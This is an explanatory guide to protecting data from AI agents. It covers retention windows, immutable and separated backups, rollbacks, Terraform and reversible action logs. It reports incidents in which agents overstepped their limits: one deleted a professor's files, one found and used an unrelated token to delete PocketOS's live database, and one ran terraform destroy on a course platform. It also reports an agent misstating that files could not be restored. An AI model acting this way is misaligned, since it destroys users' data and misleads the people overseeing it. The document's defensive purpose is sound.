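Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of notes. According to *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, Claude deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and the constitutional law notes from 2023. Claude found one incorrect page reference but did not make the requested edits.

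In the Polish translation of Claude's message in PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), Claude said that nobody could restore the files. Al Watan reports that Claude also suggested trying Dropbox, the cloud storage service. Baude did so and recovered everything. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports the recovery through Dropbox.

Baude's account is better supported than the developer's, because it comes from a named professor who published Claude's admission with it, but the cause is still unclear. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that neither the model version nor its means of accessing the files is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude ran a shell command, used a faulty tool or misunderstood the request.

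Cross credits Dropbox's version history with the recovery, while the other reports mention Dropbox but not the feature used. The files may instead have come from Dropbox's list of deleted files, where they stay for at least 30 days. Either way, Baude noticed the loss within hours, long before any of Dropbox's retention periods would have ended.

Cross also says that Dropbox's copies were outside Claude's reach. That was evidently true of the command Claude ran, but an agent that can sign in to the user's Dropbox account may be able to erase the deleted files permanently.

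### How long to keep deleted data

A longer window gives people more time to notice a mistake, and for ordinary documents the extra storage may cost little. If the company's staff and agents replace or delete 10 GB of files a day, a 30-day window holds 300 GB of old data and a 90-day one holds 900 GB. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the longer window costs $18 a month instead of $6.

Large files that change often cost more to store, because S3 stores every version in full. If an agent saves a 5 GB file 200 times in a day, the versions take up 1,000 GB. The company can limit this by having the agent save less often, without shortening the retention period for other files.

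Privacy is a stronger reason for short windows, because files in the trash can still leak. Stony Brook University warns that when someone moves a shared Drive file to the trash, the people it was shared with can still open it until it is permanently deleted. If the invoice agent shares a list of customers with the wrong person and then moves the list to the trash, that person may be able to read it for another 30 days. To prevent this, the agent has to stop sharing the file before deleting it.

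The law can also require a company to erase data early. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The organisation must do so without undue delay and normally has a month to report what it has done. A file left in Drive's trash could remain recoverable for 55 days, so the company may need to purge it by hand and find any earlier versions or copies.

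Other laws require companies to keep some records, such as tax documents, for years, so a single retention window is unlikely to suit both the invoices and the customers' personal details. The company could keep deleted invoices for well over a quarter and purge personal data sooner. Someone has to be able to purge data early to meet erasure requests, but the invoice agent doesn't need that permission.

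## Backups that the agent cannot reach

An agent with enough permissions can empty the trash, erase old file versions and delete snapshots. A backup therefore protects against an agent only if no credential the agent holds or can find can be used to destroy it. A credential, such as a password or an API token (a string of characters that a program sends with each request), proves to a service that a request is authorised. An agent may find credentials it was not given, because developers often leave tokens in files on the machine where the agent works.

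A backup can have two kinds of protection. Immutability means nobody can delete it before a set date. Access separation means only other accounts or people hold its keys, so the agent can't send a valid request to delete it.

Suppose the company locks its nightly invoice backups for 30 days but keeps them in the cloud account that the agent uses. The agent can't delete a locked backup, but an intruder who takes over the account can shut the company out. AWS describes a case in which an attacker gains root access, the highest level of control, to a backup account. The backups stay intact, but the account's owner needs help from AWS Support to get back in.

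If the backups are in a separate account without a lock, the agent cannot reach them, but an employee can still delete the wrong one while tidying up. A script that keeps only the seven newest daily copies will also delete the last good one if nobody notices the agent's mistake within a week.

### Locking files in Amazon S3

S3 Object Lock keeps a version of a file from being deleted or overwritten until a chosen date. It works only in buckets with versioning turned on. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes its two modes.

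In governance mode, most users can't delete a locked version or change its lock. A user with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can do both if the request includes a header to bypass the lock. Amazon's web console adds that header by default, so the lock doesn't stop an administrator with the permission who clicks "delete" by mistake. An agent with the same permission can add the header itself.

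In compliance mode, even the root user can't delete the version or shorten its lock, though users with the right permission can extend it. The only way to delete the version before the lock expires is to delete the whole AWS account. The company should choose the lock period carefully, because it also can't erase customers' personal data from a locked backup early.

A legal hold is a lock without an end date. Any user with the right permission can remove it at any time.

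If the agent deletes a locked file without naming a version, S3 still adds a delete marker, which an administrator can remove. If the agent names the locked version, S3 rejects the request.

A bucket can have a default lock, such as 30 days for every new file, but an upload that specifies its own period overrides the default. An agent that uploads the backups could lock one for only a day by mistake. The administrator can prevent this by setting a minimum period in the bucket's policy.

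### Vaults, separate accounts and offline copies

AWS also has a backup service that keeps copies of databases and disks in "vaults", which an administrator can lock with either a governance lock or a compliance lock. Users with sufficient permissions can remove a governance lock. An administrator can change or remove a compliance lock only during an initial grace period of at least 72 hours. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can. An agent with an administrator's credentials could therefore remove a compliance lock during the grace period.

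An air gap is the absence of any network connection. AWS sells a "logically air-gapped" vault, which stays online but has a built-in compliance lock. According to AWS, the backups sit in accounts that the service owns. Customers can encrypt them with their own key, but anyone who destroys that key makes the backups unreadable without deleting them. AWS describes a design that keeps such keys in a dedicated account.

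A company can also require several people to approve a dangerous step. AWS offers this for regaining access to a backup vault. If the company loses control of its main account, a group of trusted people can let a separate recovery account open the backups. A company can apply the same principle to deletion, so that an agent with one administrator's credentials can't delete a backup unless it can also approve the request as someone else.

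The simplest offline copy is a disk that someone unplugs and puts away. The agent can reach the disk only while it is connected, and can't delete the copy at any other time, whatever credentials it holds. The copy gets older until someone remembers to update it.

| Arrangement | What an administrator can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| S3 lock, governance mode | Delete the file or shorten the lock, with the bypass permission | An agent may have the same permission |
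| S3 lock, compliance mode | Extend the lock, or delete the whole account | The company may lose access to the account |
| S3 legal hold | Remove the hold, with the right permission | An agent may have the same permission |
| Vault, governance lock | Remove the lock, with sufficient permissions | An agent may have the same permissions |
| Vault, compliance lock | Remove the lock during the grace time only | No firm protection for the first three days or more |
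| Separate account without a lock | Delete anything in that account | People and scripts there can delete the wrong backup |
| Offline copy | Connect it and erase it | The copy may be old |
| Deletion by several people | Delete a backup once the others approve | People may approve without checking |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The company's founder described the deletion a day later, as Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

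1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
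4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.

The volume contained the live database, and deleting it also deleted its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence, as the Replit agent's was, but it fits the other details. Crane's project had safety rules in writing, but nothing enforced them.

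Railway's documentation already warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, another customer, tlonny, had asked how to prevent this, and another user replied that it didn't seem possible.

Crane complained that every Railway token had full control of the account. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single environment, but that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have been unable to delete the live volume.

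### When PocketOS got its data back

Published accounts disagree about the dates and the losses, partly because some describe the situation before Railway recovered the data.

- **Friday 24 April.** The agent deleted the volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry both give this date.
- **Saturday 25 April.** Crane published the account. PocketOS was running on a backup from three months earlier, the newest that Crane could restore. Staff at rental firms had no records of customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane helped them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
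- **Sunday 26 April.** Railway restored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, but it was the day after Crane's post.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows the date 27 April on Crane's announcement of the recovery, perhaps because of a time zone difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when Cooper got involved, but PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

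Railway reports that the customer got all its data back, and Crane confirmed the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss", but its AI-generated summary doesn't mention the recovery.

Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which backup supplied the restored data. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed the volume's own backups, but Abdelwahab writes that it made them "look unavailable". Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups.

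If Railway restored the data from its disaster backup, access separation worked, because the agent's token couldn't delete that copy. But PocketOS couldn't restore it either and had to wait for Railway. Other customers couldn't count on the same help. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* sending the same `volumeDelete` request for the wrong volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups.

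That earlier case also suggests that the agent was only part of the problem. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletions through its API skipped this delay, whether a person or an agent requested them.

### What Railway changed

Railway now applies its 48-hour hold to volumes deleted through the API as well, and it delays deleting their backups. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens for projects the user selects and leaves no token on disk.

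A 48-hour delay would have let Crane reverse the deletion on Friday. It gives less protection to a company that closes for the weekend, since a volume deleted on Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon.

Volumes still seem to be unprotected against wiping, which erases their contents but keeps the volumes themselves. After a customer replaced a live database's volume in May, a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) explained that the 48-hour period covers deleted volumes and indicated that wiped ones are treated differently. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still includes a warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

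Restoring a backup can also destroy others. When a user restores one of Railway's volume backups, Railway removes any newer backups of that volume. An agent that restores the oldest backup first could lose newer, better ones.

Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps the log in a separate storage bucket. But Railway says that turning the feature off for a single-server database deletes that bucket by default once someone deploys the change.

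The guide therefore recommends regularly exporting the whole database to storage elsewhere. It describes these exports as the only copies that survive if someone deletes the project or volume. It suggests a small scheduled service that exports the database and uploads the file to a bucket. The bucket's credentials are in that service's settings, and the guide suggests using the same script to delete old exports, so an agent that can read those settings could delete every export. A safer design puts the bucket with another provider, locks each export on arrival, and gives the upload service no permission to erase versions.

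### Mistaken agents and intruders

Much government advice on backups is about ransomware, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment. CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, advises organisations to keep encrypted backups offline and test them regularly, because ransomware often seeks out backups it can reach. In its principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that backups should withstand attempts to destroy them and that an attacker shouldn't be able to deny the customer all access. These two requirements correspond closely to immutability and access separation.

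An intruder wants to prevent recovery and may look for every backup, lock out the administrators and wait until the clean copies expire. A mistaken agent usually destroys a backup only because the backup interferes with its task or because the service deletes it along with something else. It has no reason to hide the damage or change the owner's password, so a two-day delay on deletion helps more against an agent than against an intruder.

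In other ways a mistaken agent is harder to stop. It already has access to the machine and uses valid credentials, so its requests look like ordinary work. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the PocketOS agent did look for a token nobody had given it for the task. A company should therefore assume that an agent may find any credential on the machine it runs on, even without reason to expect malice.

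### A television series without a working backup

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had been deleted. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources blamed an AI agent. They said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server, and that the deletion had destroyed hundreds of days of work. TV4 at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

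TV4 then investigated and found that human error was responsible and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Tom's Hardware included TV4's denial in its article, but the headline still blamed an agent (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). TV4's investigation wasn't independent, but it is better evidence than second-hand reports of what unnamed sources said, so the case shouldn't count as a confirmed mistake by an agent.

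TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, attributed the loss to a failed backup, though the reports don't explain how it failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again. TV4 had planned to premiere it on 22 November, about five weeks after the news broke (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*), but moved it to 2027.

### Testing a restore

A backup can fail for weeks before anyone needs it. The scheduled job may have stopped, the disk may be full, or the only person with the encryption key may have left the company. A restore test finds such problems while the original data still exists. Railway's guide sets out a test for a PostgreSQL database:

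1. Export the database to a file.
2. Create an empty database for the test and load the file into it, stopping at the first error.
3. Compare the number of rows in each table with the live database, and look at some recent rows in the most important tables.
4. Record how long the restore took and how old the file was.
5. Delete the test database.

The company can compare the two figures from the fourth step, the export's age and its loading time, with its recovery targets. If the export is 20 hours old, a target of losing no more than an hour's work is unrealistic.

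Railway's example creates the test database on the live server, which makes the test easy to run, but it works only if that server still exists. A company preparing for an agent that deletes everything should also test restoring to a new machine, using only credentials and instructions stored elsewhere. This could reveal, for instance, that the password for the backup account is in the database the company is trying to recover.

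### Intact backups of bad data

A backup can pass this test and still contain the agent's mistake. If the invoice script writes wrong totals to 400 rows on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's backup copies them. The backup still has the correct number of rows and loads without errors, and a lock prevents anyone from changing the wrong totals in it.

To detect this, the company has to check what the data mean. It could add up the invoices for a month it has already closed and compare the total with its published accounts. If the two differ, either the live data or the accounts are wrong, and the company can look for an older backup that matches the accounts.

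Whether a backup from before the mistake still exists depends on the schedule. Railway can keep daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a company has turned on all three, and the agent makes a mistake on 1 March that the accountant finds on 15 April, every remaining daily and weekly backup will contain the error. At least one monthly backup from before 1 March should still exist, but it could be up to 30 days older than the mistake.

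As with the bad update at 14:03, the administrator should load that backup separately and copy back only the old totals. Any affected invoices created after the backup will be missing from it, so the company would have to recalculate their totals from the original orders.

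## Rolling back deployments and infrastructure

Agents also release new versions of software and manage the servers it runs on. Here, "rollback" can mean running the previous version of a program, restoring its previous configuration, or restoring data, and doing one doesn't do the others.

Suppose the agent releases version 2 of the company's invoice program and changes a setting so that the program reads tax rates from a new file. Version 2 has a bug and saves 60 invoices with wrong totals in its first hour. Going back to version 1 removes the bug, but the program may still read the new file, and the 60 invoices stay wrong. If the company restores the database but leaves version 2 running, the program will soon save more wrong totals.

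### Running the previous version

Developers usually package each release under a version number and keep the old packages. To roll back, they start an old package again.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, automates this. It runs each copy of a program in a pod, which it creates from a template that names the package and its settings. When someone changes the template, Kubernetes replaces the old pods with new ones a few at a time. By default it keeps the ten most recent old templates. The command `kubectl rollout undo` replaces the pods again, using the previous template. According to *Kubernetes deployment rollback with kubectl rollout undo*, the rollback takes between a few seconds and a minute if the previous version was healthy.

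Some bad releases stop automatically. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a developer mistypes a version number, so the container image for the first new pod can't be found. Kubernetes stops replacing pods, and the three old ones keep running. But if a new version of an invoice program starts normally and then calculates the wrong tax, Kubernetes doesn't detect the error and completes the release.

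The undo command restores only the template. Developers often store settings separately, and the command does not revert those. If the agent published the faulty program under the old version number, the undo may start the faulty program again. If the agent deletes the whole Deployment (the object that holds the template), Kubernetes normally deletes the old templates too.

*Blue Green Deployment* (Fowler, 2010) describes a faster method that uses two copies of the production environment. The blue copy serves users while developers install and test the new version in the green one. A router then sends all requests to green. If something goes wrong, the developers switch the router back to blue, which is still available.

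If each copy has its own database, blue won't have the orders customers placed while green was live. Fowler suggests sending every transaction to both copies, or running the application in read-only mode for a while around the switch, so that many problems show up before it accepts new data. The two copies can also share one database, so no orders go missing. But the software architecture site arc42 points out that switching back then gives correct results only if the old version can still work with the data the new one has changed.

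### Database changes that block a rollback

Database schema changes are the most common reason an old version no longer works. Suppose the agent renames the `total` column to `amount_due` with one SQL command while it releases a version that uses the new name. The old version still queries `total`, so it fails if the company rolls back. It also fails during the release, on every pod that Kubernetes hasn't yet replaced. Barnett explains in *Backward compatible database changes* that code and a schema can't change at exactly the same time, so releasing them together causes errors even when both changes are correct.

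Deleting a column does more harm. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* spreads the deletion over three releases because it is hard to reverse. GitLab's developers write a reversal script for each deletion, but the script in the example only adds the column back, without its values.

Developers usually solve this by expanding the schema first and contracting it later. They add the new column beside the old one, move the program over in stages, and delete the old column last. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) divides this process into six phases. The table applies them to the invoice column, with A as the version in use at the start.

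| Step | Versions that still work afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `amount_due` column | A |
| 2. Release B, which reads `total` but writes to both columns | A and B |
| 3. Copy the existing totals into `amount_due` | A and B |
| 4. Release C, which reads `amount_due` and still writes to both | A, B and C |
| 5. Release D, which uses only `amount_due` | C and D; A and B would read out-of-date totals |
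| 6. Delete `total` | D |

If the company goes back to A, A will save new invoices without filling in `amount_due`. The developers have to copy those invoices' totals into `amount_due` before they release C again. They also have to let `total` be empty before step 5, or the database may reject every new invoice from D.

Other software may depend on the old column too. Microsoft advises checking the database's record of recent queries to find reports and scripts that still use the column. Blocking access to it would also reveal them, but would break them.

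After step 6, the company could still recreate `total` by copying the values back from `amount_due`, because a rename loses no information. If the change had discarded a column or merged two into one, the company would need a backup.

An agent could carry out all six steps in an afternoon, but this would defeat the purpose, because a fault in C may take days to appear and going back to B is easy only while the program keeps the old column up to date.

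### Rebuilding infrastructure from a description

With infrastructure as code, developers describe the servers, networks and databases they want in a configuration, and a program creates them. HashiCorp's Terraform is a popular tool for this. It also needs a state file, which links each name in the configuration to a real object. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the file links a server called `foo` to the identifier `i-abcd1234`.

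The command `terraform plan` looks up the objects in the state file, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match. The command `terraform apply` makes the changes.

| In the configuration? | In the state file? | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and they match | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes, but they differ | Change the object, or delete and replace it |
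| Yes | No | Create a new object |
| No | Yes | Delete the object |

Developers usually keep the configuration in Git, so they can reapply an old version. This works well for a firewall rule or the number of servers. But the configuration describes a database's type, name and size, not its rows. If the agent has deleted the invoice database, applying the old configuration creates an empty database with the same settings, unless the configuration specifies a snapshot to start from.

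Applying an old configuration can delete data. Suppose a company added a customer database last week and now applies a configuration from two weeks ago. Terraform plans to delete the database because it is in the state file but not in the old configuration.

Terraform also makes wrong plans if its state file is missing or wrong. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything again. If it is out of date, Terraform updates the entries in it but doesn't search for objects that the file leaves out, so it may create a second copy of a server that a colleague added yesterday. A state file that lists more than the user expects is the most dangerous, because `terraform destroy` deletes everything in it.

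By default, Terraform keeps its state file in the folder where it runs. HashiCorp recommends that teams use shared remote storage instead, which can also lock the file so that two people or agents don't run Terraform at the same time.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The platform's database held two and a half years of students' work. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in a newsletter (Grigorev, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*) and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*:

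1. Grigorev was moving the website of a second project to AWS. Claude advised him to create a separate Terraform setup, but he added the site to the course platform's setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to create about a hundred objects instead of five or six. Claude was running without permission prompts, and it had created some of them before he stopped it.
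3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's own commands. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop, including the state file.
4. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude suggested that `terraform destroy` would be a simpler way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev let it go ahead. The state file now listed the live platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers.

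Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but the missing state file only led Terraform to create duplicates. Bringing back the old file halfway through the clean-up exposed the live platform to deletion. At that point, a list of what `terraform destroy` was about to delete would have included the database.

The nightly snapshots disappeared along with the database. AWS Support told Grigorev that the deletion request had covered everything. Support staff then found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick answer, he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. As with PocketOS, the recovery depended on a copy that only the provider could reach.

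Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, moved the state file to Amazon S3 and gave the second project its own Terraform setup. He also exports a backup to S3 every night, separate from both the database and Terraform. Another nightly job restores the latest automated backup to a new database, runs a simple query to check it and keeps the copy as a spare.

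He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. In HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle*, `terraform destroy` stops with an error when it reaches a protected server. HashiCorp warns that this protection no longer applies if someone removes the object's entry from the configuration, because the setting is part of that entry. An agent that can edit the configuration could remove the entry, and Grigorev acknowledges that someone could also turn off AWS's protection by command. Either protection would probably still have prevented this deletion, because Claude was not trying to get around a safeguard.

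In the interview, Grigorev argues that limiting what an agent can reach is better than blocking particular commands, because a capable agent may find another way to do the same thing. He would use separate AWS accounts for development and production if he had a larger team. Working alone, he kept a single account and relies on the new backups.

### The AWS outage involving Kiro

An agent may have caused an outage at AWS in mid-December 2025. The Decoder, citing a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, writes that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system used by customers. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

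Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had enquired about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. AWS now requires peer review for access to production.

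The two accounts differ mainly over blame. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted or whether Kiro deleted the environment. If both accounts are right, Kiro chose a drastic repair and the engineer's access role allowed it. Deleting and recreating a server is a normal way to repair it if it holds no data, but the service may be unavailable until the replacement is ready.

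### Agents that undo failed repairs

Some agents repair cloud systems, and a failed repair can leave a system in worse condition than the original fault did. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a group of agents in which one detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it and a fourth reverses the repair if it fails.

STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

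*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts. A complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair attempt then works as follows:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
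3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent reverses them.

In one of the researchers' examples, the severity starts at 15. An upgrade raises it to 22 while the program is off, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. With a faulty package, the severity rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS returns the system to its starting severity of 15.

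Each attempt therefore ends either with severity no higher than before or with the system back in its earlier state, so severity between attempts never exceeds its starting level. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly.

STRATUS reverses changes much as Planarian does, but saves the earlier states of Kubernetes objects instead of database rows. It can also replace an irreversible command with a reversible one, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

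The guarantee also has limits. A repair that overwrote 400 invoice totals might not trigger any alert, and STRATUS would then keep it. The guarantee also doesn't protect customers during an attempt. While the severity is at 30, they experience a worse outage than the one STRATUS set out to fix. And STRATUS can stop its own agents from changing the system at the same time, but it can't stop an engineer working on the same fault from making changes.

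Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. Using the model GPT-4o, it solved 9, while the best of the other agents solved 6. They also tested two reduced versions:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Further attempts without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |

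Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. A difference of six problems out of 13 is hard to attribute to chance, even though the set is small. The full version needed at least one retry on more than 80% of the problems and took over three times as long as the best of the other agents.

On a second test, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with a 9.2% success rate for the benchmark's own agent. This result is weaker evidence because in eight of the problems STRATUS just restarted the failing pods. That worked because the artificial faults didn't return after a restart, but a restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

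Newer benchmarks aim for more realistic conditions. *SREGym* (2026) tests repair agents on live systems with detailed failure scenarios, and *InfraBench* (2026) evaluates both the abilities of infrastructure agents and the risks they create. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, recommends safety rules that let people roll back agents' actions, citing STRATUS as its example. It finds that the evidence for this and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and that little comes from agent applications in production.

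## Action logs for finding and reversing changes

STRATUS can reverse a failed repair because it saves the earlier state of each object it changes. An ordinary action log records who did what, when and on whose instruction. This helps people find a bad change but not reverse it, because the log omits the earlier state. A reversible log also records the exact object affected, its version, its old value and the operation that would restore that value.

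### Two entries for one change

When the invoice agent ran its script, the company could have logged the change in either way. The reversible entry below covers one of the 400 rows.

| Field | Explanatory entry | Reversible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action number | 7 | 7 |
| Time | 14:03:10 | 14:03:10 |
| Who acted | Invoice agent, for an accounts clerk | – |
| Instruction | "Correct the invoices with the wrong tax rate" | – |
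| Command | `python totals.py` | – |
| Object | Invoice database | `total` in invoice 1042 |
| Result | 400 rows changed | 1,200.00 became 1,250.00 |
| Row version | – | 3 before, 4 after |
| Inverse | – | Set `total` to 1,200.00 if the version is still 4 |

From the explanatory entry alone, the accountant can learn which command caused the problem but not what the totals used to be. Software can restore every total from the 400 reversible entries, and the version check stops it from overwriting a colleague's later edit. Those entries don't record why the totals changed or whether anyone wanted the change, but the shared action number links them to the explanatory entry, so the company can use both.

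For a deleted invoice, the old value is the whole row. The database proxy that Guo and colleagues built keeps log entries of this kind.

### Where to record

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The instruction, the model's replies, each tool call and its output | Individual changes made inside a script |
| Tool proxy, between the agent and a service | Each request, and often the old values, which it can fetch first | Requests that bypass the proxy |
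| Operating system | The files and programs that each process uses on that machine | The purpose of a change, and its effects on other machines |
| Receiving service | Every change to its own data, whoever made it | The instruction, and the agent's identity if it used a person's account |

For the invoice script, the harness records a single command. A proxy for MCP requests records nothing if the script connects to the database directly. The operating system can record that the script opened a connection, but the traffic is usually encrypted before it reaches the operating system. Only the database is certain to handle all 400 changes. An administrator can save the old rows with a trigger, a small program that the database runs at each change. PostgreSQL's write-ahead log also holds the changes, but it isn't designed for reversing one transaction.

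The company therefore needs to record each change in at least two places, with the instruction in the harness and the old values in the database. The harness can send the action number with the database connection so that the company can match the two records.

### Why the agent shouldn't keep the log

An agent can describe only what reached its context. The invoice agent saw a message that 400 rows had changed, but not the old totals. An agent's account can also be wrong, as when Replit's agent insisted that nobody could restore the database.

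Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system from Meta that takes logging out of the agent's hands. It divides the agent into separate components that communicate through a shared log, to which they can only add entries:

1. The driver calls the model and logs the action that the model proposes.
2. One or more voters check the proposal and log their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another call to a model.
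3. The decider counts the votes and logs its decision.
4. If the decision is to go ahead, the executor carries out the action and logs the result.

Because the proposal is in the log before anything happens, a crash can't erase the evidence that the agent was about to act. If a proposal has a decision but no result, someone needs to check how far the action got.

Each component can add only certain types of entry. This matters most for the executor, which runs code that the model wrote. If the executor could log votes, faulty or hostile code could approve its own actions. The executor does log its own results, and Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that bad code could alter it to report false results from then on. An investigator could still compare the approved actions with the actual state of the files and databases. The separation was incomplete in the researchers' own tests because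 the driver ran alongside the executor.

Like a backup, the log also needs to be on another machine, where none of the agent's credentials can change or delete entries.

To test recovery, the researchers had an agent compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each of 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until one run exceeded a three-minute limit, then stopped that run and gave its log to a second agent. The second agent found that 1,184 folders were done and that the first agent had used a very slow method to list files, so it wrote a faster version. Its investigation took about half a minute, and the new code finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

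This single run shows that a log can help an agent continue interrupted work. It doesn't test undo, because the task only added lines to a file. LogAct's entries record the code to run, not the values it will overwrite. To recover, a model reads the log, inspects the environment and decides how to finish or reverse the action. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee a clean result.

### Following a mistake through a provenance graph

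Provenance is the record of where data came from. Software can store it as a graph, with a link from each instruction to the actions that followed, and from each action to the data it produced. In the invoice case, one path through the graph runs:

clerk's instruction → edit to `totals.py` → run of the script → 400 totals → monthly revenue report → draft tax return

A second path runs from the totals to the 40 emails. If the accountant first notices a wrong figure in the revenue report, they can follow the links backwards to the script, then forwards to the tax return and the emails, which they might not have thought to check.

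The dependency graph is useful only if its links are precise. If it records only that a report read the invoice table, every report that used the table looks contaminated, including one that counts invoices by postcode. A graph that records which rows and columns each report read can show that the count didn't use the changed data. Even a detailed graph will miss some links, such as when a colleague retypes a total into an email.

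Precise links are harder to draw with a language model, because any text in its context may have influenced its reply. Once an agent has read a wrong total, a conservative graph marks everything the agent does later in the session as possibly affected. The agent may also save a conclusion to its memory without noting the source. *Always-On Agents* cites work showing that memory stores become hard to correct when they contain conclusions without their sources.

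For code, the command `git blame` shows which Git commit last changed each line of a file. In January 2026, Cursor published Agent Trace, a proposed open format for recording which lines an agent wrote and which conversation produced them. Such a record helps a developer find every line from a faulty session, but the developer still has to retrieve the old code from an earlier commit.

### Rewind, repair and replay

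Brown and Patterson's undo facility for email servers worked out much of this in 2003. It has three stages:

1. **Rewind.** The operator returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the problem in any way they like, such as correcting a spam filter or replacing the mail software.
3. **Replay.** The undo software repeats everything that users have asked for since the snapshot, this time on the repaired server.

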